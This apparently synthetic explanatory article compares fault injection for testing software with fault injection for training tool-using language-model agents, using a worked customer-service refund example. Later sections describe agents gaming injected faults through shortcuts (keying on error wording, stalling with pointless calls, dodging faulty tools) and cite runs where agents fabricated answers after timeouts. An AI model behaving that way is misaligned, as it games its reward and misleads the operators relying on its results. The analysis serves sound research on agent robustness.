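# Injecting faults to test software and injecting faults to train learning agents

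## What is fault injection, in software testing and in agent training?

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately causing faults under controlled conditions to observe or change how a system responds. A fault is a failure in something the system depends on. For example, a server crashes, a network connection drops, a remote service takes so long to reply that the caller stops waiting (a timeout), or the service replies immediately with a wrong value. The program that produces the fault, called the injector, controls when the fault occurs, its type, how long it lasts and what message, if any, the caller gets back. Software engineers use injectors to test programs. In 2026, several research groups also built them into the environments where they train agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools and reading the replies over many steps.

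Many real faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to reproduce on a live system, so waiting for them is a poor way to study them. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of garbled communication between language-model agents, gives these reasons for injecting faults. Error-handling code also runs only when something fails, so it can sit in a program for years without anyone seeing it work. Meiklejohn (2022), in *What is Chaos Engineering?*, takes it as common knowledge among programmers that most software errors come from untested error-handling code.

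Engineers inject faults at several stages. While testing a single component, they might force one function to raise an error and check that the calling function handles it. When they later join the components, they can trigger larger failures and check that the error handling works across them. Fault injection in production, on the live system that serves real users, is usually called chaos engineering, according to the short history in *TripleAgent* (2018), a paper on Java programs.

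### A chaos experiment in four steps

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the founding document of chaos engineering, came out of the video-streaming company Netflix and describes an experiment in four steps. Meiklejohn's account of a Netflix experiment illustrates each step.

1. Define the steady state, a measurable output of the system that marks normal behaviour. Netflix counts how many video streams start successfully per second. The number rises and falls through the day but differs little from one week to the next.
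2. Hypothesise that the steady state will continue in two groups, a control group without the fault and an experimental group with it. Netflix engineers might predict that stream starts will hold steady without the bookmarks service, which remembers where each viewer stopped watching.
3. Introduce events of the kind that happen in the real world, such as crashing servers, failing hard drives or broken network connections. In the example, 1% of traffic goes to a control cluster and another 1% to a cluster that cannot reach the bookmarks service.
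4. Compare the two groups and try to prove the hypothesis wrong. A gap between their steady states, here between their rates of stream starts, counts against it.

The result depends on code that someone wrote months earlier. If the home page has no error handling for a missing bookmarks service, the page fails to load and stream starts drop in the experimental group. If the code does handle the failure, perhaps by showing a row of popular titles instead, stream starts may hardly change.

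The document calls a weakness found in this way "a target for improvement", but the experiment doesn't fix it. An engineer has to trace the drop in the graph to the missing handler, write one and release the new version. Meiklejohn describes a Netflix tool called Monocle that ran such experiments automatically and filed the results as tickets. Netflix switched it off two months after launch because unaddressed tickets were piling up. O'Reilly's *Why Do Chaos Engineering?*, a chapter from a book by Netflix engineers, also separates repair from experiments, advising teams that already know of a serious weakness to fix it before experimenting.

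### How an agent learns

An agent responds to errors through its policy, the rule by which it picks its next action from everything it has seen so far, rather than through error-handling code of this kind. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, write the policy as π(a | h), the probability of action a given the history h. An action is the name of a tool plus the arguments to pass to it, and the history includes the user's request and every earlier reply. The policy is stored in the model's weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, so there is no line of code for timeouts that someone could find and read.

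In reinforcement learning, the training program has the agent attempt a task several times. The attempts differ because the policy samples its choices from probabilities. A grader gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The program then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, making the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely, and moves to the next task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, describes the same cycle of sampling, grading and updating.

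"High-scoring" usually means high compared with other attempts at the same task. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, had their models attempt each travel-planning task eight times. In this kind of training, the program calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training then makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

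Trainers use the reward to define good behaviour, sometimes in quite specific terms. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on retail customer service with faults injected. An agent that finished the task earned up to 1 point, with a deduction for taking very long. An agent that failed could earn up to 0.3, depending on how many of the required actions it got right. Either way, making the same call four or more times cut the reward to zero, so an agent that kept retrying a broken tool could lose its entire reward.

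### Between the agent and its tools

The injector sits between the agent and its tools and receives each tool call first. It can let the tool run and return the real reply, or it can substitute a different one. The agent receives text either way, and the text need not reveal that a failure is artificial.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) draws a random number for each tool call to decide whether to return the real answer, an error message or an altered answer. Its settings range from light, where 5–10% of calls fail, to heavy, where 25–30% fail. Zhou and colleagues always intercept the agent's first tool call and return one of six kinds of error, such as a timeout, so that the fault occurs at the same point for every model. To make the failures realistic, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, logged 177,700 tool replies from nine public benchmarks and found 24,510 errors. They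 sorted these into eight families and drew the injected failures evenly from the families, so that an agent in training would encounter the rare kinds often enough to learn from them.

Gupta and Zhou and colleagues used these injectors to evaluate agents, Dong and colleagues used theirs in the training loop, and Chen and colleagues used one injector for both. The injectors are much alike, and someone reading only an injector's code could not tell whether it was used for testing or training.

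Their injectors simplify timeouts. After a real timeout, the caller knows that no answer came but not whether the request went through. Chen and colleagues designed their injector so that when it reports a timeout, the tool has not run and nothing has changed. After a real timeout, repeating a request to read a record is harmless, but repeating a request to pay someone may pay them twice.

### One timeout, two systems

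Suppose a customer tells an online shop's customer-service agent that her headphones arrived broken and asks for her money back. The agent has tools to look up orders and issue refunds, and it can pass the case to a human colleague. It must look up the order before refunding anything, because the order record shows who bought what and for how much. But the look-up tool times out.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk to test automated graders. The written procedure tells the agent to verify the customer, find the order, read the policy and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund. But the refund tool pays out whether or not the agent has checked eligibility, so it is up to the agent to follow the procedure. Mohammadi's reason for this design is that a real payments service would also pay out.

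How the agent should respond depends on the fault. If the look-up will work on a second call, it should retry. If that tool is down for the day but another, such as a search of the customer's account, shows the same order, it should switch. If no route to the order remains, it should escalate, which means stopping and reporting that it cannot complete the refund. Chen and colleagues set up their training episodes in these three ways, deciding in advance whether the original route stays open, only an alternative does, or none does.

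Suppose first that the shop has no agent, only a conventional program that handles refund requests. The program calls the look-up with a time limit of five seconds, but its programmer never considered what happens when the limit passes. When it does, the program carries on with an empty order record and crashes at the refund step. An engineer injects the timeout and sees the crash. She injects it again and gets the same crash, because the program doesn't learn from timeouts, however many she injects. She reads the log and adds a few lines that retry the look-up twice and, if that fails, send the case to a human. She reruns the test, and it passes. Real defects of this kind can be very small. Zhou and colleagues cite one in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, where the default setting placed no limit on waiting, so a slow tool could hang an agent forever.

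Injected faults do not change the program under test. Any change to it between tests is an edit that someone made and can identify.

When a language-model agent with fixed weights works at the support desk, the same timeout can lead to different results. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected timeouts into office-style tasks for four language models, with repeated calls set to succeed half the time. Across all four models, 60.0% of runs ended with the right answer, 25.3% ended with no result or an admission that the agent had none, and 14.7% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. These figures mix weak models with strong ones and easy tasks with hard ones, so they don't give the odds for any single agent, but they show the range of things an agent may do after a timeout. At our support desk, the worst of these would be a refund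 for an amount the agent had made up.

During training, the agent might attempt the headphones case eight times, with the injector timing out the first look-up each time. The grader gives 1 point if the right amount reaches the customer after a successful look-up, and 0 otherwise. In three attempts the agent repeats the call, finds the order and refunds the right amount. In three others it apologises and ends the conversation, and in the last two it skips the look-up and refunds whatever sum the customer mentioned. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each success has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The update makes every choice in the successful attempts somewhat more likely, including the choice to repeat the look-up straight after a timeout message. In the next round the agent may retry in four of eight attempts, and after many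 rounds over many cases, it may retry in nearly all of them.

Training can also fail to start. If all eight attempts had ended in an apology, every reward would have equaled the average, leaving the update no difference to learn from. Chen and colleagues found that without partial credit for incomplete tasks, every attempt got the same reward on 38% of their training tasks. They added partial credit and, during training, gave the model written hints about which tools could replace others, so that some attempts would happen to recover and could be reinforced.

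No one read logs or wrote retry code during this training. The agent was a learner, so its results on the injected faults changed its behaviour, and each round of eight attempts began with a slightly different agent. Fault testing was developed for systems that don't change during testing, and three of its usual questions are harder to answer for a learner. The first is coverage, meaning which of the possible faults the injector has tried and what that tells anyone about an agent that has practised on the same faults. The second is regression, meaning what keeps the agent from going back to refunding blind after a timeout, given that no line of code contains the repair. The third is confidence, meaning how far the shop should trust an agent that passes a fault test to handle a fault the injector never produced.

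## What changes when the system learns from the faults?

Coverage, regression and confidence are harder to judge for a learner because its score on any fault, unlike a fixed system's, depends on which faults it has practised on.

Let f stand for a fault, such as "the order look-up fails once and then works" or "the order look-up stays down all day", and let s stand for a system. The score that s earns when f occurs is r(s, f). At the support desk, a correct refund might score 1 and an escalation to a human 0.5. The field distribution p gives each fault's share of real cases, so p(f) = 0.2 means that f occurs in 20% of them. To get the system's field score, multiply its score on each fault by that fault's share and add up the results:

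field score of s = Σ p(f) r(s, f)

### Measuring a fixed system

Engineers seldom inject faults in the proportions in which they occur in the field. If a fault occurs once in ten thousand cases, they have to inject it far more often to see it at all, so the injected distribution q differs from the field distribution p. This mismatch does little harm when the system is fixed. As long as the injected fault resembles the real one, r(s, f) is the same in the test and in the field, so engineers can multiply each test result by p(f)/q(f) to recover the field score.

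The repaired refund program tries the look-up at most three times and, if it still fails, sends the case to a human. It scores 1 when the look-up recovers in time and 0.5 when the tool stays down. The engineer runs 100 tests, 50 with a short failure and 50 with a lasting outage, and the average score is 0.75. Suppose 80% of failures in the field are short and 20% are lasting. Each short-failure result gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each outage result gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted total is 50 × 1.6 × 1 + 50 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 90, or 0.90 per test, which is the program's field score. If outages become more common, she can change the weights and reuse the same 100 results.

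In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) distinguished between injecting faults to remove defects from a system's protective mechanisms and injecting them to forecast how well those mechanisms will work in operation. For forecasting, they recommended choosing faults from those expected in operation and refining the estimates with the rates at which different classes of fault occur.

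Failing to weight injections can badly distort a result. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015), in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, studied faults in which radiation flips a single bit of a computer's memory. Testers save work by grouping faults that have the same effect. If a program writes a value in one step and reads it seven steps later, a flip at any point in between has the same effect, so one injection can stand for all seven. But some values stay in memory for millions of steps and others for only a few, and the longer a value stays, the more likely a flip is. In one test program, the share of faults that did no damage was 53.8% when every injection counted equally and 87.1% when each counted in proportion to the size of its group. Across the four program variants they examined, the unweighted figures were off by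 9 to 33 percentage points. They add that weighting doesn't matter to someone who only wants to find bugs, since an unrealistic fault can expose a bug as well as a realistic one.

Weighting can't make up for a fault the engineer never injected, because q(f) is zero and the weight p(f)/q(f) is undefined. If the system doesn't change, this is only a missing measurement. She can inject the fault next week and add the result to the earlier ones, which still hold.

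### When the scores shape the system

When an agent learns from the injected faults, its score on each fault depends on the training mix q. The agent s_q, trained on q, has a field score of Σ p(f) r(s_q, f). To find out whether training on the real mix p would have produced a better agent, the shop needs Σ p(f) r(s_p, f), the field score of an agent that nobody has trained. Reweighting the results of s_q can't supply that score, because reweighting changes how much each result counts but not the results themselves.

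The training log is even less informative, because its averages combine results from hundreds of slightly different versions of the agent, and later updates have overwritten nearly all of them.

The mix of faults often changes during training too. Chen and colleagues trained in five phases. In the first, the original tool always stayed available, so retrying could work. Tasks that required switching to another tool began in the second phase. Tasks with no working route began in the fourth, where they made up 10% of the total, rising to 25% in the fifth. The program moved to the next phase once the agent's results passed set thresholds, such as an average reward above 0.25 for three rounds, so the faults the agent met depended on how it had done in earlier rounds. *SENTINEL* (2026) links training to performance more closely by generating new tasks from the agent's own failures. In standard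 reinforcement learning, the data already shift as the policy changes, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes adaptive training mixes as adding a second shift.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows the dependence on q. They trained small models from the same starting point with the same code and varied only the training data. One of their tests put misleading labels on tools, so that a wrong tool might have a name suggesting it was fast or cheap. After training on clean tasks, the model made the right call in 18.8% of these tests. Training on altered request wording and altered lists of available tools raised this to 23.0%. When the training data also included misleading labels, with the total number of examples unchanged, accuracy reached 30.3%. These are three values of r(s_q, f) for the same f, so the model has no single score on misleading labels that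 is independent of its training data.

Where q(f) is zero, the reward doesn't constrain the agent's behaviour, but that behaviour can still change. Every choice comes from the same weights, so an update that improves one response can alter others that training never tried. Zhou and colleagues kept tool errors such as timeouts out of the training data, yet those errors lowered accuracy by 23.1 points in the model trained on altered tasks, compared with 31.5 points in the model trained on clean ones. The change happened to be for the better, but the reward had not steered the response to timeouts and would not have penalized a change for the worse.

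### Three ways to handle a failing look-up

Suppose the support desk's injector makes each of the agent's first two calls to the order look-up fail with probability 0.4 and always lets the third succeed. Completing the refund scores 1, escalating scores 0.5, and running out of steps scores 0. The agent could follow one of three policies. Policy A retries without limit. Policy B tries twice and then escalates. Policy C tries three times and then escalates, the rule the engineer wrote into the refund program.

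A and C complete every refund because the third call always works, so both score 1.00. B succeeds on its first call with probability 0.6 and on its second with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, both calls fail and B escalates for half a point. Its score is 0.6 + 0.24 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92.

Suppose the tool stays down in 20% of field cases. A keeps calling until it runs out of steps and scores 0 on those cases, while B and C escalate and score 0.5. A's field score is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, B's is 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.836, and C's is 0.8 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

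| Policy | Training score (look-up always recovers) | Score when the tool stays down | Field score (tool stays down in 20% of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: retry without limit | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B: try twice, then escalate | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.836 |
| C: try three times, then escalate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Training pushes the agent away from B, although B does better in the field than A. It also gives no reason to prefer C to A, because they differ only in what they do after a third failure, which never happens in training. Reweighting can't help, because lasting outages have a share of zero in q, so the weighted training scores cover only the other 80% of field cases. A and C still tie at 0.80, and B comes last at 0.736.

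A single test that blocks the look-up for the whole task distinguishes A from C, because A runs out of steps and C escalates. A fails every time, so nobody needs to repeat the test or know how common outages are. The same test doesn't distinguish B from C. That requires a test with the short failures that the agent trained on.

The example injector's numbers are close to those used by Chen and colleagues, who let each call go through cleanly with probability 0.6 and allowed at most two random failures in a row on the same tool. They also blocked some tools for entire tasks, partly because under random failures alone "indiscriminate retrying may appear robust". Without the blocked tools, their injector would have missed much the same problem as the one in the example.

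Training might not leave A and C level for long. Suppose that, in a group of eight attempts, seven complete the refund and one gives up and escalates after two failures. The average reward is 0.9375 and the standard deviation about 0.165, so the attempt that escalated has an advantage of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38. The update makes escalating after two failures much less likely. The same weights determine what the agent does after three failures, so the update may make escalating less likely there too, turning an agent that behaves like C into one that behaves like A. Some agents also start out inclined to keep trying. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models without any fault training. In as many as 22.2% of trials, a model responded to a fault by calling the same tool at least three times in a row, though seldom with an identical call.

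### When the injected mix does not matter

C does at least as well as A and B on both kinds of failure, so it is the best of the three under any mix. If e is the share of training tasks in which the tool stays down, A averages 1 − e, B averages 0.92 − 0.42e and C averages 1 − 0.5e. C averages more than A whenever e is above zero, and it is the best choice whether outages make up 1% of training or 50%. More generally, if one policy is best on every fault, it is also best on any mix that contains all the faults, and the exact proportions don't matter as long as training finds that policy.

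Training may well not find C, whose lead over A is only 0.005 per task at 1% outages. If none of the agent's attempts escalates after a third failure, the update cannot reinforce doing so. If the attempts include only A and B, B scores higher than A only when outages exceed about 14% of training tasks. An injector set to 5% would therefore favour A, by 0.95 to 0.90, even where B is better in the field.

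The tests by Zhou and colleagues are an example of this. Each test has a correct tool call, so a perfect policy would get full marks on every alteration, and any mix would do. But the models were far from perfect, and their accuracy on the mislabelled tools ranged from 18.8% to 30.3% depending on the mix. The choice of mix can therefore matter even when one policy is best on every alteration, because the learner may not reach that policy.

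Sometimes the best policy depends on how common outages are. Suppose a third call carries a penalty of 0.3 points because the customer has to wait through a long time limit. On short failures C now scores 1 − 0.16 × 0.3 = 0.952, compared with 0.92 for B. When the tool stays down, C scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, compared with 0.5 for B. C is therefore better when outages occur in 5% of cases, by 0.914 to 0.899, but B is better when they occur in 20%, by 0.836 to 0.802. The two policies score the same at just under 10%. An agent trained at 5% would learn to make the third call, and would lose points by doing so in the field if outages were more common there than that. Chen and colleagues used a similar penalty, halving the reward when the agent made the same call three times.

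After two failures, the agent can't tell whether the tool is about to recover. Where 5% of tools stay down, the probability that this is one of them is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.16), or about 25%. Where 20% stay down, it is about 61%. The agent sees the same two error messages in both cases, so the right action depends on how common outages are.

In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) describe when the mix of training situations affects the best policy. If training includes every situation that occurs in the field, changing the mix changes the best policy only where the agent can't be sure, from everything it has seen so far, which situation it is in. If an error message reveals that a service has closed for good, the agent can learn a separate response to that message, and the mix affects only how much it practises that response.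 Their example of unresolved uncertainty is a self-driving car on roads where ice is rare and hard to spot. Training that keeps choosing icy roads because they are the hardest can produce a car that drives very slowly in fair weather.

They also propose a remedy, which is a serious objection to any claim that a skewed training mix must produce a skewed agent. Their method still picks hard situations more often than they occur. When the agent acts, however, the simulator draws the hidden condition with its real-world probability, given what the agent has seen, and works out the consequences from that. In the look-up example, the injector could choose tasks with two failures at any rate, but it would then make the tool stay down in 61% of them, as in the field. In experiments in two domains, agents trained this way were robust, while the method without the correction failed because of the skewed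 mix. In principle, a simpler correction is to multiply each attempt's advantage by p/q before the update, so that training optimizes the field score from the start.

Both corrections require knowing the field distribution, which is usually the hard part for tool failures. Chen and colleagues describe their mix as a severe stress test and "not an estimate of real API failure rates" (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). Jiang and colleagues' remedy also needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. Neither correction helps with a fault missing from training, where the policy can go wrong without any signal. Jiang and colleagues assume that this case does not occur.

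### Freezing the agent

Once training stops and the weights are frozen, tests no longer change the agent, so the notation for a fixed system applies again. The agent still counts as fixed even though its output is random, but r(s, f) now stands for an average over many runs. Testers can inject any mix of faults, weight the results by p/q, and fill gaps later with new faults.

A frozen checkpoint can score very differently under different fault mixes. Chen and colleagues tested their small model at several failure rates before any fault training. It passed 21.6% of tasks when 40% of calls failed or returned altered data, and 53.2% when 5% did. Both scores are correct for the same model, but neither measures how it would perform after training at that failure rate.

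Repeated tests also don't establish how well the training method works. After fault training, the same model passed 26.4% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over five repeated evaluations, against 20.1% before. These evaluations measure one checkpoint's score fairly precisely. But Chen and colleagues trained each model only once, and they point out that repeated evaluations don't measure how much the result would vary if they trained it again. Another team following the same recipe would get a different agent, and its score could differ by more than 1.2 points.

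Some agents keep learning even though their weights are frozen. Chen and colleagues gave their model a written memory that listed, for each tool and type of error, the estimated chance that a task would still end well after that error. They instructed the agent to retry when the estimate was high. In one version the estimates stayed fixed throughout the test, and in another the program updated them after every task according to whether the agent had succeeded. With frozen weights and a memory that began with no information about the errors, the model passed 33.7% of 1,339 tasks with fixed estimates and 40.8% with updated ones. Because the updates changed the system during the test, the 40.8% doesn't measure the performance of a single fixed agent.

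The mix of injected faults also affects the agent's later behaviour through the updated memory. If nearly every injected failure clears on a second call, the estimates rise, and an agent deployed with this memory will retry tools that are down for the day. Chen and colleagues restored the starting memory before each run and kept the tasks in a fixed order, which makes the run as a whole repeatable, but a tester who wanted to measure the agent as a fixed system would have to freeze the memory as well as the weights. Adjusting within a single task is different, because an agent that reads an error message and tries another tool is following its policy, and the next task begins with an empty history.

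Freezing doesn't help if the team then uses the scores to choose which checkpoint to keep. Suppose the shop has frozen copies of A, B and C and releases whichever does best on short failures. It will discard B and pick between A and C at random, exactly as training would. The important distinction is therefore between measuring a system without affecting it and using scores to select which system to keep. Zhou and colleagues kept measurement and selection apart by choosing among their checkpoints with 79 validation examples, separate from the 199 tasks on which they built their final tests.

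### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

This resembles Goodhart's law, usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Among agents that nobody has trained on faults, one that recovers well from short failures might also tend to handle long ones sensibly, and the short-failure score would then be a fair guide to both. Training strengthens whatever raises that score, including retrying without limit, so the link between the two can break. A's score of 1.00 still accurately measures how it handles short failures, but training on the score destroys its value as evidence about anything else, and a separate test can replace that evidence. Goodhart's law alone doesn't identify which test is missing, but the notation does, by picking out the faults where q(f) is zero or where the mix decides the best policy.

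Performative prediction, a field of machine learning, studies a related loop in which a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that defined the field, gives the example of a bank that judges a borrower likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which can itself affect whether the borrower pays. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this effect with a distribution map D(θ), which maps a model's parameters θ to the data that appear once the model is in use. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that the field isn't Goodhart's law renamed, because it works out how deployment shifts the data and looks for models that do well on the data they bring about.

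In fault training the influence mainly runs the other way, from the data to the system. The training mix q determines s_q, while the real mix p does not change. With an adaptive injector, the agent's results also determine the next q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, in which a model fits the world as it is, from steering, in which it changes the world. In these terms, a tester who uses an injector on a frozen checkpoint is learning about the agent, while a trainer who uses the same injector is steering it.

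The mix of faults in the field can also depend on the agent. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could lead to excessive retrying against real services. If thousands of customer-service agents keep calling a struggling look-up tool, the extra load could keep it down for longer. The policy that handles lasting outages worst would then make them more common, and each candidate agent would need its own p.

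This can happen even with ordinary programs. In one of the two programs that Schirmeier and colleagues tested, added protection against memory errors raised the share of faults that did no damage from 87.1% to 98.8%. But the protection made the program run more than thirty times as long, which gave radiation far more time to flip a bit. Once they allowed for the longer run time, the protected version was more than five times as likely to fail as the unprotected one.

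## What can an agent learn from injected faults other than how to recover?

Training strengthens whatever an agent did before it earned a high reward, and recovering from a fault is only one way to earn one. The agent may instead come to depend on the exact words of the error message, the point in the task where faults occur, or a gap in the grading. Such habits are shortcuts, because they earn reward on injected faults through some feature that faults in the field don't share. A shortcut and a general recovery can score equally well as long as the injector stays the same. A tester can tell them apart by changing the feature but keeping the fault, for example by changing only the wording of a timeout message.

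Conventional code is less exposed to shortcuts because reviewers can read its error handling. A handler usually branches on an error code, such as HTTP status 503 (service unavailable) or 403 (access forbidden), and reviewers can see which codes it covers. An agent's policy has no such list, so testers have to work out from its behaviour what triggers a retry. Programmers can still write most of the same shortcuts by hand.

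### The wording of the error

An agent can learn to respond to the wording of an injected error rather than to the fault itself. Chen and colleagues word a timeout as "Error: request timed out after 30s", while Zhou and colleagues use "Tool execution timed out". Suppose the support desk's injector always uses the first message. Attempts that repeat the look-up after that message succeed, so training reinforces repeating the call when those words appear. The habit may well spread to other wordings, since a language model already treats "deadline exceeded" as meaning much the same thing, but the reward doesn't require it to. If the agent has learned this shortcut, its recovery rate will fall when only the wording changes.

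Code that searches the text of an error has the same weakness. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, built a program that sorts failed tool calls by the words in the reply. For instance, "timed out" usually marks a failure as temporary, and "permission denied" marks it as one that the agent can't fix. They froze the rules before trying them on ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools whose messages they hadn't seen. The program attached the right advice to 29.8% of the announced errors, the wrong advice to 3.9%, and none to the other 66.3%. With a program like this, though, anyone can look up which phrase is missing and add it.

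### The same error, delivered differently

The way an error reaches the model can matter as well as its wording. In their main experiments, Woo and colleagues kept the content of an error fixed and changed how it was delivered. An agent normally sees a failure as a tool reply, somewhere in a long record of messages. The researchers either left it there or removed the failed call and restated the error in a note in one of the user's messages. In some cases they also added a sentence of advice, such as that retrying should work. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and ran them so that the same input always gave the same output. They did not train the models, so the results describe models in use.

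The first study used 60 scenarios with three kinds of error. The model should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct the call after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after one it can't fix. When the error stayed in the tool reply and the model got no advice, five of the first six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and restated the error in a note, the same five almost always took the right action on temporary and fixable errors.

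But moving the error also did harm. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, no longer recognised when to give up. It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call, but otherwise in 0 of 60, even when told "Do not call any tool again." In the second study, Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the ordinary tool reply. That fell to 2% when the researchers deleted the failed call and put a note with advice into the earlier user message, and rose to 100% when they kept the failed call and put the same note into a new user message.

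Most models were much less sensitive to that last difference. Without the two Llama models, the average gap between the two placements of the note was about zero. On failures inserted into real coding sessions, one model took the right action in 57.8% of cases when the researchers kept the failed call and 45.6% when they removed it. A second model showed no clear difference.

Woo and colleagues also tested a practical version, which detects errors with the word rules described above and adds a note with advice. It raised success on ToolMaze's announced errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on the tasks from Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The gains on ToolMaze come from the advice and the placement together.

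The finding matters for training because every injector puts its errors in a particular place and format, usually without anyone thinking of this as a choice. If all the training faults arrive as one kind of tool reply, the policy can learn to depend on that feature too. Woo and colleagues' experiments can't show whether fault training would strengthen or weaken that dependence, but testers can use their method to find out, by delivering one injected error to a frozen checkpoint in several forms.

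The way a fault is delivered can break ordinary code too. Suppose a function that used to raise an exception (a signal that interrupts the program when something fails) starts returning an empty result instead. A caller that only checks for exceptions will continue as if the call had succeeded. A programmer can find that mistake by reading the two functions together.

### Faults that keep to a schedule

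Zhou and colleagues' rule of always failing the first tool call suits a test. In training, it would teach the agent that only the first call fails. The agent might learn to start with a harmless call, such as asking for today's date, and look up the order only after the fault had passed. Signs of this would include a pointless opening call, or an agent that recovers from a fault at the first call but gives up when the same fault comes at the fifth. The closest equivalent in ordinary software is a program that retries its database connection at start-up but has no handler for a connection that drops an hour later.

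A cap on consecutive failures, such as Chen and colleagues' limit of two, lets an agent learn when the failures will end. As the retry example showed, it can also hide an agent that would never stop retrying. An agent that had learned to rely on the cap should do worse when a tester raises it. In one test, Chen and colleagues raised it to three and also raised the total number of failures per task, and their trained model's pass rate fell only from 43.8% to 41.8%. That drop is little more than the spread between repeated evaluations, so it is at most weak evidence that the model relied on the cap. A programmer can make the same mistake by setting a retry limit of three because the simulated service in the test always fails twice, but other people can see that limit in the code and question it.

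The rate of faults can also mislead an agent. About 14% of the tool replies that Dong and colleagues logged were errors, though these came from benchmarks and are only a rough guide to live services. Chen and colleagues' injector spoils 40% of calls. An agent that meets faults in every attempt may learn to doubt good replies and make every call twice, and it gets little practice at tasks without faults. A worse score on fault-free tasks is a sign of this problem.

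In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with faulty tool replies and with simulated users who were vague or changed their minds, and tested it on food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Score with disturbances | Score without disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No disturbances | 16.00 | 21.25 |
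| Disturbances in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Disturbances in some attempts, increasing gradually | 21.50 | 22.25 |

The model trained with disturbances in every attempt did worse than the one trained without them, even on the disturbed test. The researchers attributed this to unstable training. The scores fit that explanation at least as well as a learned habit of distrust, since the model was barely better than the untrained one on undisturbed tasks and may have learned very little.

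A handler runs the same code after one timeout as after a thousand, but the rate of faults can affect settings that engineers tune during tests. Many services use a circuit breaker, for example, which stops calling another service once too many calls have failed. A team that sets the failure threshold under an unrealistic rate of faults may choose a poor value.

### Passing without meeting the fault

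An agent can also pass a fault test because the fault never affected it. Kaynar and colleagues aim each fault at a particular call, and in 118 of their 2,100 runs with a planned fault the agent never made that call. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault was supposed to cut a reply short, it fired but changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. When a fault returns wrong data, two runs may contain the same fault and end in the same result even though a later tool call exposed the error in only one of them, according to *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove.

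During training, the reward would favour routes that avoid the faulty tool. Sometimes that is good behaviour, but it teaches the agent nothing about recovery. Where each reply has some chance of being spoiled, an agent can also meet fewer faults by making fewer calls. Chen, Cai and colleagues found that their trained model made 11.4 tool calls per task under disturbance, against 13.9 for the untrained model, while the numbers on undisturbed tasks hardly differed. They infer that the model had stopped making redundant calls, which is plausible, but the count alone doesn't show whether some of the missing calls were useful checks, such as confirming that a support desk customer is eligible for a refund.

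Evidence from a neighbouring field also suggests that a rising score may not mean an agent has learned to recover. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studied models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image, with no injected faults. Training mostly reduced the errors that having the tool caused on questions the models could already answer. It did much less to help them use the tool to correct wrong answers.

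A trainer can detect this kind of pass by logging whether each fault fired and whether it changed the reply, then calculating the recovery rate only from attempts where both happened. Ordinary software tests can also pass because a fault never fired, but a coverage tool can show that the error handler never ran.

### What the reward pays for

Suppose the order look-up is down for the day and there is no other way to find the order. The agent should escalate, but many training set-ups don't reward escalating, so an agent trained in them has no reason to learn when to stop. Some researchers exclude such cases from training. Dong and colleagues keep a task with injected failures only if recovery is possible, and Chen, Cai and colleagues choose disturbances that leave the task solvable.

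The way the program calculates advantages can make this worse. Suppose an agent attempts one refund eight times, four without faults and four with the look-up down all day. The four clean attempts succeed and get a reward of 1. In the other four, the agent correctly escalates and gets 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each escalation has an advantage of −1, and the update makes escalating less likely even though the agent could have done nothing better. Chen, Cai and colleagues compute advantages separately for clean and disturbed attempts. Here, that would give each escalation an advantage of 0, so the update wouldn't make escalating more or less likely. Dong and colleagues pool the two groups so that disturbed attempts aren't compared only with one another.

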